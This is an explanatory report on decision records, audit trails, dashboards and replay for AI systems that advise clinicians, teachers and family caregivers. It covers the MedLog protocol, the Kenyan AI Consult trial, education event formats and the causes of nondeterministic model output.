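# Audit logs, traces and dashboards for AI systems that advise clinicians, teachers and family caregivers

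## AI advice to caregivers and the records it leaves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise many people who look after someone else. For example, a nurse gets a warning about a patient's notes, a daughter asks a chatbot why her father has stopped sleeping, and a teacher receives a draft comment on a pupil's essay. All three are caregivers in the broad sense that they act on the advice for a person in their care. Most newer systems run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which generate text in response to instructions.

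AI tools are already common in health care and home caregiving. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 377 US health systems and providers that had piloted or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025. About one in four US adults cares for a loved one at home, and *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Spruill, 2026) reports that many of them are turning to AI. The products they use have often had little expert vetting. More than 150 apps exist for dementia care, and *A Taxonomy of Mental Health and Technology Needs* (Wang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a fifth state that their content is based on evidence or had input from clinicians or researchers.

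How much anyone can later learn about an AI system's advice depends heavily on what the software stored at the time. One can ask a colleague about a bad suggestion, but with a model there is nobody to ask, and the same question a week later may bring a different answer. In medicine, Noori and colleagues found no broadly adopted standard for recording each use of AI.

### Three parties to one piece of advice

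Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came into a clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

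*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a clinician's notes in the background and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns. Clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow alert, but they must view and acknowledge a red one before they can continue.

The model advised Njeri, she acted, and the boy bore the result. The model worked only from what Njeri had typed and had no contact with the boy or his family. If she had ignored the yellow alert, he would have been sent home with a diagnosis of a cold, and his family would have had no reason to suspect that a warning had appeared.

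The third party may see little even when everyone follows the rules. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same tool that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. When asking for consent, staff told patients that clinicians would have help from an AI tool. But the patients never saw the interface, and the researchers did not tell them whether their own clinician had the tool switched on. Clinicians could accept, modify or disregard the tool's suggestions. Patients also don't see overrides, which are recorded choices to reject or change what the AI recommended.

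Outside trials, patients may not know that AI is involved. Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, surveyed 313 patients of a San Francisco health system. Only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosing disease, and 92% wanted to know when clinicians used AI tools in their care. Only 5% of those invited replied, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Not every patient cares about being told. One participant in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of his physician, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

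The same arrangement turns up outside clinics:

- Spominko AI is a pilot chatbot from the charity Alzheimer Slovenija. It answers questions from family carers using only the charity's own website, and Alzheimer Europe's *Alzheimer Slovenija presents a new digital assistant* (2026) warns that its answers do not replace medical advice.
- PACEE coaches parents through conversations about feelings with children aged three to six. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PACEE*, tried it with 16 families; it suggests what the parent might say next, and afterwards it produces a report on how the parent did.
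- Tutoria drafts feedback on students' short answers, which the teacher can accept, edit or rewrite. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, examined 1,349 drafts and found that teachers sent 77.8% of them on unchanged.

How much the third person (the student, child or relative) sees varies between these systems. A student who gets feedback through Tutoria usually reads the model's own words, though nothing in the text shows where it came from. A child whose parent uses PACEE takes part in the conversation, and the software transcribes what the child says. Someone with dementia can also ask Spominko AI a question directly, without a caregiver in between. Other advice is mainly about the caregiver. Carey, a research chatbot that 16 family carers tried out in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025),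 offers emotional support to people looking after a relative with dementia, so it affects the relative only indirectly.

### Records, traces and dashboards

A decision record stores the input and output of one use of an AI model, along with when and for whom it was used and what followed. For the boy in Nairobi, a full record would hold Njeri's notes as they stood at that moment, the yellow alert and its wording, the time, a link to his file and, added later, the referral and the diagnosis. MedLog, a protocol that Noori and colleagues propose, creates one such record for each call to a model.

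One log entry is often not enough to record a consultation. AI Consult works throughout a visit, so it may produce several alerts, and a yellow alert may turn green once the clinician adds a missing measurement. A trace links decision records and intermediate steps through shared identifiers, so a reader can follow a multi-step answer in order.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, gathered 28,977 complete writing cycles from a platform used by 120 schools. Each cycle contains the pupil's first draft, the model's raw suggestions, the teacher's final version of those suggestions, and the revised essay. Even with these records, the researchers had to estimate which final suggestions came from the model. They converted each suggestion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. They attributed a final suggestion to the model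 if it scored above 0.75 for similarity with any raw suggestion, and otherwise to the teacher. This rule could credit a teacher with the model's idea if the teacher had reworked it heavily.

An audit trail is a still broader, time-ordered record of a system's life that includes configuration changes and human approvals as well as decision records. The Kenyan trial shows why configuration changes belong in it. A temporary configuration error gave AI Consult to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it, causing 45 protocol violations before the team fixed it. Decision records from those visits could look ordinary, and a reviewer would need an entry for the changed setting to understand why they exist.

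A dashboard summarises many decision records as rates, trends and alerts for the people who oversee a system. *AICoFe* (2026) describes one for university teachers. It lists all the feedback sent to each student, the share that each of three language models contributed, and how much the teacher changed the text. Teachers can use it to notice their own habits. Any summary loses some detail. A dashboard showing only that 77.8% of Tutoria drafts went out unchanged would hide how much the teachers differed. About half of the 117 teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth revised roughly two-thirds of theirs.

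The access log of an electronic health record, which many hospitals call an audit log, shows who opened which file and when. Hospitals had such logs long before they had language models, and researchers have used them to study how clinicians work. But Noori and colleagues point out that these logs do not capture the use of AI models. An access log could show that Njeri opened the boy's file that day, but it would not include the yellow box.

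A model card describes a model's design, test results, intended use and known weaknesses. Developers write it before deployment, so it can't include anything about a particular visit. A card for GPT-4o would also leave out much of what shaped AI Consult's alerts, because the tool's makers gave the model a long prompt of their own. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, that prompt contains context specific to Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, along with a summary of clinical guidelines and sample red, yellow and green responses.

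Model cards and access logs both have some use for someone reading a decision record. A MedLog record points to the model's card, and it can include access-log data on what a clinician did after viewing the advice.

### Four questions for an auditor

Someone who reviews these records, perhaps a hospital safety officer or a lawyer for a child's parents, may want to know what happened, why the model gave the answer it did, whether the advice was good, or who is responsible for it. These questions are easy to confuse, and the records are more useful for some than for others.

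Reconstructing what happened means putting the notes, the alert, the clinician's response and the patient's later course in order. This depends as much on the links between entries as on the entries themselves, and those links sometimes fail. In the Kenyan trial, 13 of the patients who had consented could not be matched to an entry in the medical record, even though research staff were on hand.

The most obvious evidence of what caused a model's answer is its rationale, the text the model generates to explain that answer, including any visible step-by-step reasoning. (Developers often call such reasoning a "reasoning trace", which is different from a trace of linked records.) Njeri's alert came with a short rationale, the raised heart rate. A rationale may not reflect what produced the answer, and the degree to which it does is called faithfulness.

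Investigators can also gather evidence by replay, running the recorded input again, either unchanged or with one element altered, to see whether the answer changes. For example, they could give the model the boy's notes with a normal heart rate and see whether the yellow alert still appears. An unchanged replay may not reproduce the original wording, because the trial ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps randomness in word choice low but doesn't remove it.

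Judging whether the advice was good requires a standard from outside the record. In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs behind red alerts. They rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. In a separate assessment of the clinicians, who had followed the advice fully in 195 of these encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, the panel considered their choice justified in only 284. Clinicians can evidently receive sound advice and not use it well. Because the sample included only red alerts, the review could not identify visits where the signal stayed green but should have been red.

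The trial's patient outcomes were also inconclusive. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this adjusted figure as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A single child's outcome is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

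More than one organisation may be responsible for the advice an AI system gives. The company that supplies the system is usually called the provider, and the hospital, school or service that uses it is called the deployer. With AI Consult, OpenAI supplied the model, EasyClinic supplied the record software around it, and Penda Health used the combined system in its clinics. Treating clinicians kept full responsibility for managing their patients. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product fell outside its oversight.

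The common arrangement of leaving responsibility with the clinician assumes that the clinician catches mistakes. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, cite an experiment in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained errors. More than half failed to find and fix all the errors, and 35% to 45% submitted erroneous drafts unedited. A record could accurately list a physician as the approver of any of these messages, even those that still contained errors.

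## What the record of one piece of advice contains

MedLog, which Noori and colleagues first posted in October 2025, is modeled on syslog, a protocol that lets many different computers send event messages to one central log. Each MedLog record has nine fields.

A single answer can rest on many calls to a model, each with its own record. In a pilot in San Diego, a language model helped fill in a hospital's quality reports on sepsis care. The software had the model answer each question seven times and took the majority answer, which produced a median of 63 records per patient.

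### The nine fields

The header holds the time of the call, the time the software fetched the input data, the MedLog version, and identifiers for the server and the event. Without it, nobody could put events in order or find the other records from the same consultation. The gap between the two times can matter. If the software fetched blood results at noon and called the model at 6 p.m., the model worked from results at least six hours old.

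The model field identifies the model and its exact version, and points to its model card and a description of its training data. Where no such description exists, the field lists the version of the training data and any databases the system searched. If this field is empty, an investigator can't tell whether a bad answer came from the version now in use or one the provider has since replaced.

The user field identifies the person or software that called the model. Only the software process that made the call is required, so a record can comply with the protocol without naming a person. Noori and colleagues recommend adding the people behind that process where possible. They note that a call is easier to attribute to one clinician in an outpatient clinic than on a ward, where a team shares the work. Without a named user, it may be impossible to establish who received the advice, and so who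 should have acted on it.

The target is the person or thing the output is about, such as the boy in Nairobi or an insurance claim. Without a target, nobody could match Njeri's yellow alert to the boy's file or add his later diagnosis to the record.

The inputs are everything the model received. For a language model, that includes the user's question and the standing instructions that the deployer or provider wrote. If an input is very large, such as a scan, the record can hold an identifier that leads to it. Reviewers need the inputs to judge the answer, because the same advice may suit one patient and endanger another. Replay also requires the inputs.

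The artifacts field holds material the system produced or fetched while preparing its answer, which may include reasoning steps, retrieved documents, exchanges between AI agents and confidence scores. It is the main place to look for why the model answered as it did, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. The outputs field holds what the system showed to people, including any explanation, along with any risk score used to decide whether a human should review the record. Without this field, nobody could establish what advice the caregiver saw.

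The outcomes field records what the caregiver did next and what happened to the patient. If nobody fills it in, the records can show what a model advised but not whether anyone followed the advice or whether it helped. Feedback is users' ratings and comments. Without it, a reviewer may never learn that a nurse thought at the time that the advice was wrong.

The protocol has no separate field for overrides. It describes outcomes as including whether a clinician gave a suggested treatment. But a pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, which used a model to monitor patients for worsening tetanus, stored clinicians' responses to the model's alerts under feedback. Two hospitals could therefore record the same override in different fields, and anyone comparing their override rates would need to check which field each hospital uses.

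### How a record grows

The software builds each record from a series of messages to a central collector. The first message, sent when the call starts, creates the event identifier and fills in the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages carry the same identifier, so they can add artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as these become available, including a diagnosis that arrives three weeks later.

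The first message goes out when the call starts, so a failed call still leaves a record, with inputs but no output. Someone investigating why a caregiver got no warning can use this to tell a failed call from one that never happened. A missing output doesn't prove that the call failed, though, because the model may have answered and the message carrying its output may have been lost.

*An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) describes a much smaller system where a similar distinction was useful. Its AI agent reviewed the first author's sleep data and adjusted reminders on a phone. It ran eight times over seven days and made only one change, adding a reminder to take an afternoon walk. The agent saved a log on every run, which helped the researchers tell a run that ended in no change from one that had failed. However,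 the agent wrote the log itself, so a run that crashed early might have left no log.

Noori and colleagues advise against delaying the model or its alerts until logging finishes. That is sensible in an intensive care unit, but it means advice can reach a caregiver even when logging has failed.

### An invented case: a baby with a fever

The following case is invented. At 02:10, a parent writes to a clinic's online assistant that their 10-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.2°C. The assistant searches a store of guideline passages and passes the best match to a language model. The model's reply is to wait until morning. A full MedLog record might look like this:

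| Field | Entry | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, server, MedLog version, time of the call | 02:10:07 |
| Model | Name and exact version of the language model, link to its model card, name and date of the guideline store | 02:10:07 |
| User | The clinic's chat service, acting for the parent's account | 02:10:07 |
| Target | The baby's patient number | 02:10:07 |
| Inputs | The clinic's standing instructions; the parent's question, with the baby's age (10 weeks) and temperature (38.2°C) | 02:10:07 |
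| Artifacts | Retrieved passage: a temperature of at least 39°C puts an infant of 3 to 6 months at intermediate risk or above | 02:10:09 |
| Outputs | Advice to keep the baby comfortable, wait until morning and then ring the clinic; triage level "low" | 02:10:12 |
| Outcomes | Hospital admission at 07:45 with a suspected serious infection; link based on patient number and closeness in time | Two days later |
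| Feedback | None | |

The advice contradicted the fever guideline for under-fives from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. The guideline classes children younger than three months with a temperature of 38°C or higher as high-risk. If a health professional assesses such a child remotely, for example by telephone, and finds no immediate threat to life, the child needs a face-to-face assessment within two hours. The parent should therefore have been told that someone needed to examine the baby in person by about 04:10.

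NICE adds that some vaccinations can cause fever at this age, but it makes no exception for vaccinated babies. The two-hour rule is for health professionals, but it would be hard to justify a looser standard for software that gives the same kind of advice.

The retrieved passage is a real NICE recommendation, but it applies to older infants. Its threshold is 39°C, so a temperature of 38.2°C looks unremarkable. An investigator who finds this passage in the record has a plausible explanation for the bad advice and can test it by replaying the question with the correct passage. If the answer changes, the search step was probably at fault. The model was also partly at fault, because its input included both the baby's age and the passage's age range, and its answer didn't account for the mismatch.

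### Compact and detailed records

The clinic's logging policy determines how much of this record would exist. MedLog allows compact records for monitoring a whole health system and detailed ones for reconstructing particular cases. They differ mainly in the artifacts field, which is optional. A clinic might store artifacts for every call during a pilot or after a major update, and later only for a random sample and for calls that seem risky. It could also keep summaries for years and delete the details sooner.

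Storage is the main reason to limit what each record contains. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would generate gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog.

If the clinic saved details only when the risk seemed high, it would have no detailed record of the call about the baby with a fever, because the assistant rated that call as low-risk, which was part of the mistake. If the clinic also kept details for a random one in twenty calls, it would have a 5% chance of finding the passage. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that risk-based capture may favour cases that people already recognise as unusual. A clinic could partly avoid the problem by also saving details when a call meets a condition that doesn't depend on the assistant's rating, such as any question about a baby under three months.

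The passage might also be kept in the model's prompt, since systems of this kind usually paste the retrieved text there, and MedLog counts prompts as inputs. Even a compact record would contain the passage if the clinic stored the whole prompt, but not if it stored only the parent's message.

MedLog has a minimal version for places with few resources, which records only the header, model and outputs. In the invented case, this would preserve the advice to wait but not necessarily the baby's age or temperature. NICE's guideline allows home care for children with fever who have only low-risk features, so without those details a reviewer would have no reason to flag the record as dangerous.

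The pilots also differed in when they created a record. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the software stored a prediction for each patient every five minutes, whether or not the prediction set off an alarm. The tetanus pilot created a record only when the model's estimated probability crossed 50%. Records kept only above a threshold can reveal false alarms, but they would contain no entry for a patient whose decline the model missed.

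The Bern records held pointers to the hospital's database instead of copies of the data. This saves space and keeps sensitive content in fewer places. But if someone later corrects a patient's chart and the database doesn't keep the old value, the pointer may lead to a number the model never received.

### Outcomes, shared accounts and consumer chatbots

Outcomes are hard to record because they may take months or years to appear, often in another organisation's files. If the parent had driven the baby to a hospital that shares no data with the clinic, the outcomes field would have stayed blank, just as it would for a baby who recovered at home, so anyone who counted blanks as good outcomes would overrate the assistant.

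Even when the outcome is known, its cause may be uncertain. The parent may have waited because of the advice, or because there was no car and another child was asleep. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong each link is. A doctor's statement that the advice delayed treatment would generally be better evidence than the order of events alone.

Shared accounts make the user and target fields less reliable. If two parents use one login, the record can't show which of them read the advice. If siblings share an account, the software might attach the question to the wrong child, and anyone later searching for outcomes would look in the wrong file. None of MedLog's four pilots involved conversations with patients or relatives, so it isn't yet known how well these fields work for families.

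A larger gap is advice people get outside any institution. Hospitals can add MedLog without changing the model by placing software between their applications and the model to record each call. But a parent who asks a consumer chatbot on their own phone bypasses that software. Noori and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that their records may understate how much people use AI.

*Designing an AI companion to support informal caregivers in role transition* (Walter, Pengel and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. It encourages people to recognise that they have become carers and recommends support services from a database that the researchers compiled. The chatbot kept no user data after the session, but OpenAI stored the interactions for up to 30 days. Seven carers tried it during video interviews, and the interviewers had no access to the chatbot's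 screen, to protect the carers' privacy.

This is a reasonable way to treat people who are discussing a sick relative, but it leaves little to investigate. If a carer complained about a bad recommendation two months later, neither the chatbot nor, under that limit, OpenAI would still have the conversation, and the best remaining evidence might be a screenshot. The researchers would like the chatbot to remember earlier conversations so it can support carers for longer, which would require it to keep more.

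Sometimes only the user has an accessible record. The college students in *AI in the Wild* (2026) submitted their chat files for analysis, and an earlier study that it cites used ChatGPT histories that 36 undergraduates had exported. A parent who asked for advice about a sick baby could do the same. Such a file can preserve the wording of the advice, but it may lack the provider's hidden instructions or the exact model version, and the user decides which conversations to share.

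### Event formats in education

Schools and universities have had standard formats for recording activity since before the current chatbots. The two main ones are the Experience API (xAPI) and Caliper. Both describe an event roughly as a sentence with a subject, verb and object, such as "a pupil started a quiz" or "a teacher opened an essay."

1EdTech's *Caliper Analytics 1.2 Specification* (2020) requires six properties for every event: an identifier, a type, an actor, an action, an object and a time. Optional properties include the software involved, the session and anything the interaction generated. The specification lists 21 specific event types, including ones for forums, grades, feedback and searches, but none specifically for AI.

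Suppose a teacher asks a language model to draft a comment on a pupil's essay. A Caliper event could record the teacher as the actor, the essay as the object and the draft as the thing generated. However, the base event has no specific place for the model's version, its instructions or any passage it retrieved. To keep these, a developer would have to put them in a catch-all property called "extensions" and choose names for them. A better grade on the pupil's next essay would normally be a separate event, and someone would have to connect the two.

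Next Software Solutions' *Tracking Synthetic Media and AI Tutors* gives a sample xAPI record of an AI tutor answering a question about workplace safety. The record includes the text of the answer and links the exchange to a longer chat session, much as MedLog links related calls. Vendor-defined extensions record the model, the response time (980 milliseconds) and the number of tokens, or chunks of text. The entry for the model is just "grok-4", which may not be enough to identify the exact version.

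If every vendor invents its own extensions, a school that uses several AI tools will struggle to compare their records. Two tools could both follow the standard and still store the model's name under different labels. MedLog avoids this particular problem by giving the model its own field, although far fewer organisations have tried it.

The education formats also differ in purpose, since MedLog is built around the model's answer, while Caliper mostly describes what learners and teachers do. *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026) describes a system that AI-ALOE, a US research institute for AI in adult learning, spent a year building at Georgia Tech. It combines student records, course software and several AI tools. The team translated events from the AI tools into Caliper so that instructors can spot students at risk of falling behind and decide what each one needs next. Instructors can do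 much of this without knowing which version of a model answered a student's question, but someone investigating a wrong answer would need to know. AI-ALOE plans to work with 1EdTech to develop the design into a reference architecture that other institutions could adopt.

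## Tracing advice back to model versions, sources and approvals

A decision record identifies the model behind a piece of advice, but the model is only one part of the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imagined assistant called NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care clinicians. A vendor built it by fine-tuning (further training) a general language model on de-identified visit notes. The health system approved a limited rollout in adult primary care and expects clinicians to check every draft.

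Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal lab results or scans. In many of these cases, the clinician had used NoteAssist to write the note. The tool may have left out recommendations, clinicians may have relied too much on its default plans, or the tool may have had nothing to do with the delays. To find out, the office needs to know how the system was set up on the day of each visit. Ojewale and colleagues say that in many real deployments this information is spread across vendor documents, health record settings, developers' tools and email threads.

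### What to link to a record

| Component | What to link | What it might reveal about the late follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release of the general model and of the vendor's fine-tuned version | Whether the delays began after an update |
| Instructions | The prompt template in force that day | Whether someone had removed a line about abnormal results |
| Generation settings | Temperature, length limit and similar settings | Whether a length limit cut off the end of some plans |
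| Retrieved documents | Any passages the tool fetched, and the version of the collection they came from | Whether the tool used an outdated follow-up protocol |
| Safety filters | The filters in force, and any that fired | Whether a filter removed part of a draft |
| Rollout scope | The clinics and users who had the tool on that date | Whether people were using it outside adult primary care |
| Approvals | Who authorised each change, when and on what conditions | Whether anyone reviewed a change before it went live |

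Copying all of this into every decision record would be wasteful. Ojewale and colleagues instead give each model, dataset and deployment a stable identifier. A reviewer can take the deployment identifier and time from a record and look up the settings in force at that moment. This works only if the log records every change. Nobody would think to report an accidental change, like the configuration error in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, so the software needs to log settings automatically.

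A stricter option is to tie each record to the versions it depended on. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions, such as sending a referral, against a hospital's rules. Each rule has an identifier, a version number, an owner and named approvers. Each decision record contains a digital fingerprint of the rule versions in force, and the system also records which version of the checking software was used. The software is a proof of concept that its developers have run on past hospital data but not in live care.

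### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues divide their audit trail into three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters create an entry whenever something happens, such as the end of a training run, a change to a prompt template or the release of a new version. People add the decisions that software can't observe, and the design has three types of entry for them:

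- An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset or extending the rollout to more clinics.
- A risk waiver allows a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or within a limited scope.
- An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that the vendor completed its evaluation.

Each of these entries records who made the decision, their reasons, the model or deployment it covers, any conditions, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment. Suppose a waiver let two pediatric clinics start using NoteAssist in June, before anyone had tested it on children's notes, and expired at the end of that month. If the clinics were still using the tool in August and the trail had no later approval, a reviewer would know that this use was unauthorised. If the same information were in an email thread, the reviewer might never find the expiry date.

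The store layer keeps entries in an ordered log that accepts additions but not edits. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so reviewers can detect later changes. In the use layer, a reviewer can check that the log is intact, retrieve all entries for one deployment between two dates, compare two versions, and export the relevant part for an investigation. A hospital could also require approval before any deployment, which would make it easy to search for deployments that lack it.

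An approval entry, like a physician's approval of a drafted message, doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed what was approved. In the small open-source version that Ojewale and colleagues built, the approver types a command and fills in a few fields, which someone in a hurry could do without opening the evaluation report.

The same software stores fingerprints of requests and responses, with an optional short preview, to keep personal information out of the audit trail. A reviewer can use a fingerprint to check whether a given text is the one the model received, but can't recover the text from it. The reviewer would still need the decision record to see the wording of a NoteAssist draft.

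Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. If late follow-ups doubled in the week after a template change, the template would be a likely cause, but a lab backlog or the loss of two nurses at a clinic could also explain the increase. The safety office would still have to read patients' charts, and it could compare clinics with and without the new template. NoteAssist is also a made-up example, and the paper leaves it to future research to study how investigators use such trails in practice.

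### Records split between vendor and hospital

No organisation would hold all the records for NoteAssist. The vendor would know which notes it used for training, how follow-up instructions were worded in them, and how often the tool omitted follow-up in tests before release. The hospital would know when each unit received which version, which templates were active, and whether clinicians had to review drafts. If the drafts often left out repeat blood tests, the hospital could see this in its records, but only the vendor could check whether the training notes left them out too. The company that made the underlying general model might also hold relevant records.

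Vendors may be unwilling to share raw logs, which can contain trade secrets or other hospitals' data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that vendors instead publish signed pointers, which are signed references to entries in their own logs. Each pointer includes a few details that aren't sensitive, such as the model version and a fingerprint of the test report. If the hospital later obtains the report, it can use the fingerprint to confirm that the vendor hasn't swapped it. The pointer doesn't give the hospital the right to read the report, so it would be wise to negotiate access before buying the product.

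A hospital can also log its calls to the model without the vendor's help by using intermediary software, as Noori and colleagues suggest, but that software records only what passes through it. If the vendor's servers add instructions after a call leaves that software, or the model's provider changes a filter, the hospital's log won't show the change.

### Tracing advice to a guideline

Many clinical tools, like the assistant in the invented fever case, retrieve passages for the model to use, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose a system of this kind that would let a reader trace every claim to a source.

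The system would first translate the clinician's wording into standard medical terms, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. It would then search a curated collection where each item is labelled with its authors, date, type and strength of evidence. The model would write an answer with a reference for each claim, and a logger would save the question, the retrieved sources and the answer. For a guideline, the log would include the exact section and version.

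Updates to the collection would go into the same log, so a reviewer could see what the collection contained on the day of the advice. If a guideline changed in March, a reviewer should judge advice from February against the older version, to be fair as well as accurate.

Alu and Oluwadare proposed the framework but built no prototype and ran no experiments, so it isn't known how often the system's citations would be correct.

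Even a correct citation doesn't prove that the source determined the answer. Language models absorb a lot of medical knowledge in training, so a model might have given the same advice without the retrieved passage and then cited whichever passage fitted best. Alu and Oluwadare criticise existing tools for attaching evidence after the reasoning is done, and they want the model to reason only from the retrieved sources. It is hard to see how they could guarantee this, because telling a model to use certain passages doesn't remove what it learned before. Their own design also has a separate "citation generator" to ensure that the answer comes with references.

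Checking that a source exists is much easier than checking whether it supports the claim and applies to the patient, which usually takes a knowledgeable reader. Wu and colleagues inserted made-up policy identifiers into 200 proposed actions for synthetic patients, and ClinGuard caught at least 99% of them. The passage in the fever case was genuine, but it was about older infants. Replaying the case without the passage, or with an altered version, can help show whether the passage influenced the advice.

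### Why a replay may give a different answer

A replay is informative only if the investigator restores the conditions of the original request. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes several things that can differ between runs, including the search results, the available tools, the computers that run the model, and the random choice of words. If a guideline tool searches its collection again during a replay, it may find newer documents, and the replay would then test a different system. The investigator should instead supply the passages recorded during the original request.

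The random choice of words works as follows. A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four options that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top option has a 64% chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. At 0.1, the setting in the Kenyan trial, it would be above 99.99%. But if the two leading options scored only 0.05 apart, the software would choose the lower one about 38% of the time even at 0.1.

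The software makes these choices with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If the record includes the seed, and the model, input, software and hardware are unchanged, a replay should match the original exactly. Some commercial services let customers set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may promise only to try to reproduce the output, because the systems behind the service can change.

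In the San Diego sepsis pilot, which used Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B, Noori and colleagues measured how consistent the seven answers in each run were. Across 48 patients, the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, and they agreed completely for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. Agreement was higher on facts that the notes stated outright, such as whether the patient had refused treatment (98.9%), than on questions that required the model to interpret the notes, such as identifying an infection (86.4%).

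Average agreement was 90.0% on whether a note indicated that the patient had already been discharged, but for 36.6% of patients at least one answer differed from the others. Both figures can be true because Noori and colleagues compared answers in pairs. If one of seven answers differs, 15 of the 21 possible pairs still match, so agreement in that set is 71%. Averaging this with the many unanimous sets produces a high figure. A hospital that saw only the overall agreement of 95.4% could easily miss that answers to one question were unreliable for over a third of patients.

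With majority voting, a single odd answer had no effect on the report. A tool that asked the model only once might have shown that answer to a clinician. The seven answers came from the same run, with the same model and notes, so the results don't show how closely a replay months later would match. All seven answers can also agree and still be wrong.

### Variation at temperature zero

A model can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and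 eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The model's answer to a nurse may therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service then, and no hospital can record that number. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes the same effect, so the problem remains current.

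*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compared several models and types of chip, found that the effect of tiny rounding differences was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A replay is therefore least dependable when the model was close to undecided, for instance between telling a parent to wait and telling them to go to hospital.

One replay is therefore weak evidence, and investigators should run many, though even many replays can miss a rare answer. Suppose a caregiver had received the "New York City" version, which came up in 0.8% of the answers. An investigator who repeated the request 100 times would have about a 45% chance of never seeing it. Failure to reproduce an answer in the decision record isn't good evidence that the record is false.

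Organisations that run a model on their own computers can remove this source of variation. When the Thinking Machines engineers changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes similar work on SGLang, another program for running models. A hospital might reasonably accept slower answers for a tool that gives urgent advice, or use this mode only for investigations.

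### Updated and retired models

Most deployers use models that run on a provider's computers, and the provider can change these models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version behind the same model name without telling anyone. A hospital's records would then show the same model name before and after the change. To detect such changes, a hospital could ask the model the same test questions every week and look for shifts in its answers that are larger than the usual variation.

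It also helps to use and record a dated model version where the provider offers one. OpenAI, for example, has offered both "gpt-5-mini", a general name that can point to different versions over time, and "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", which refers to one version.

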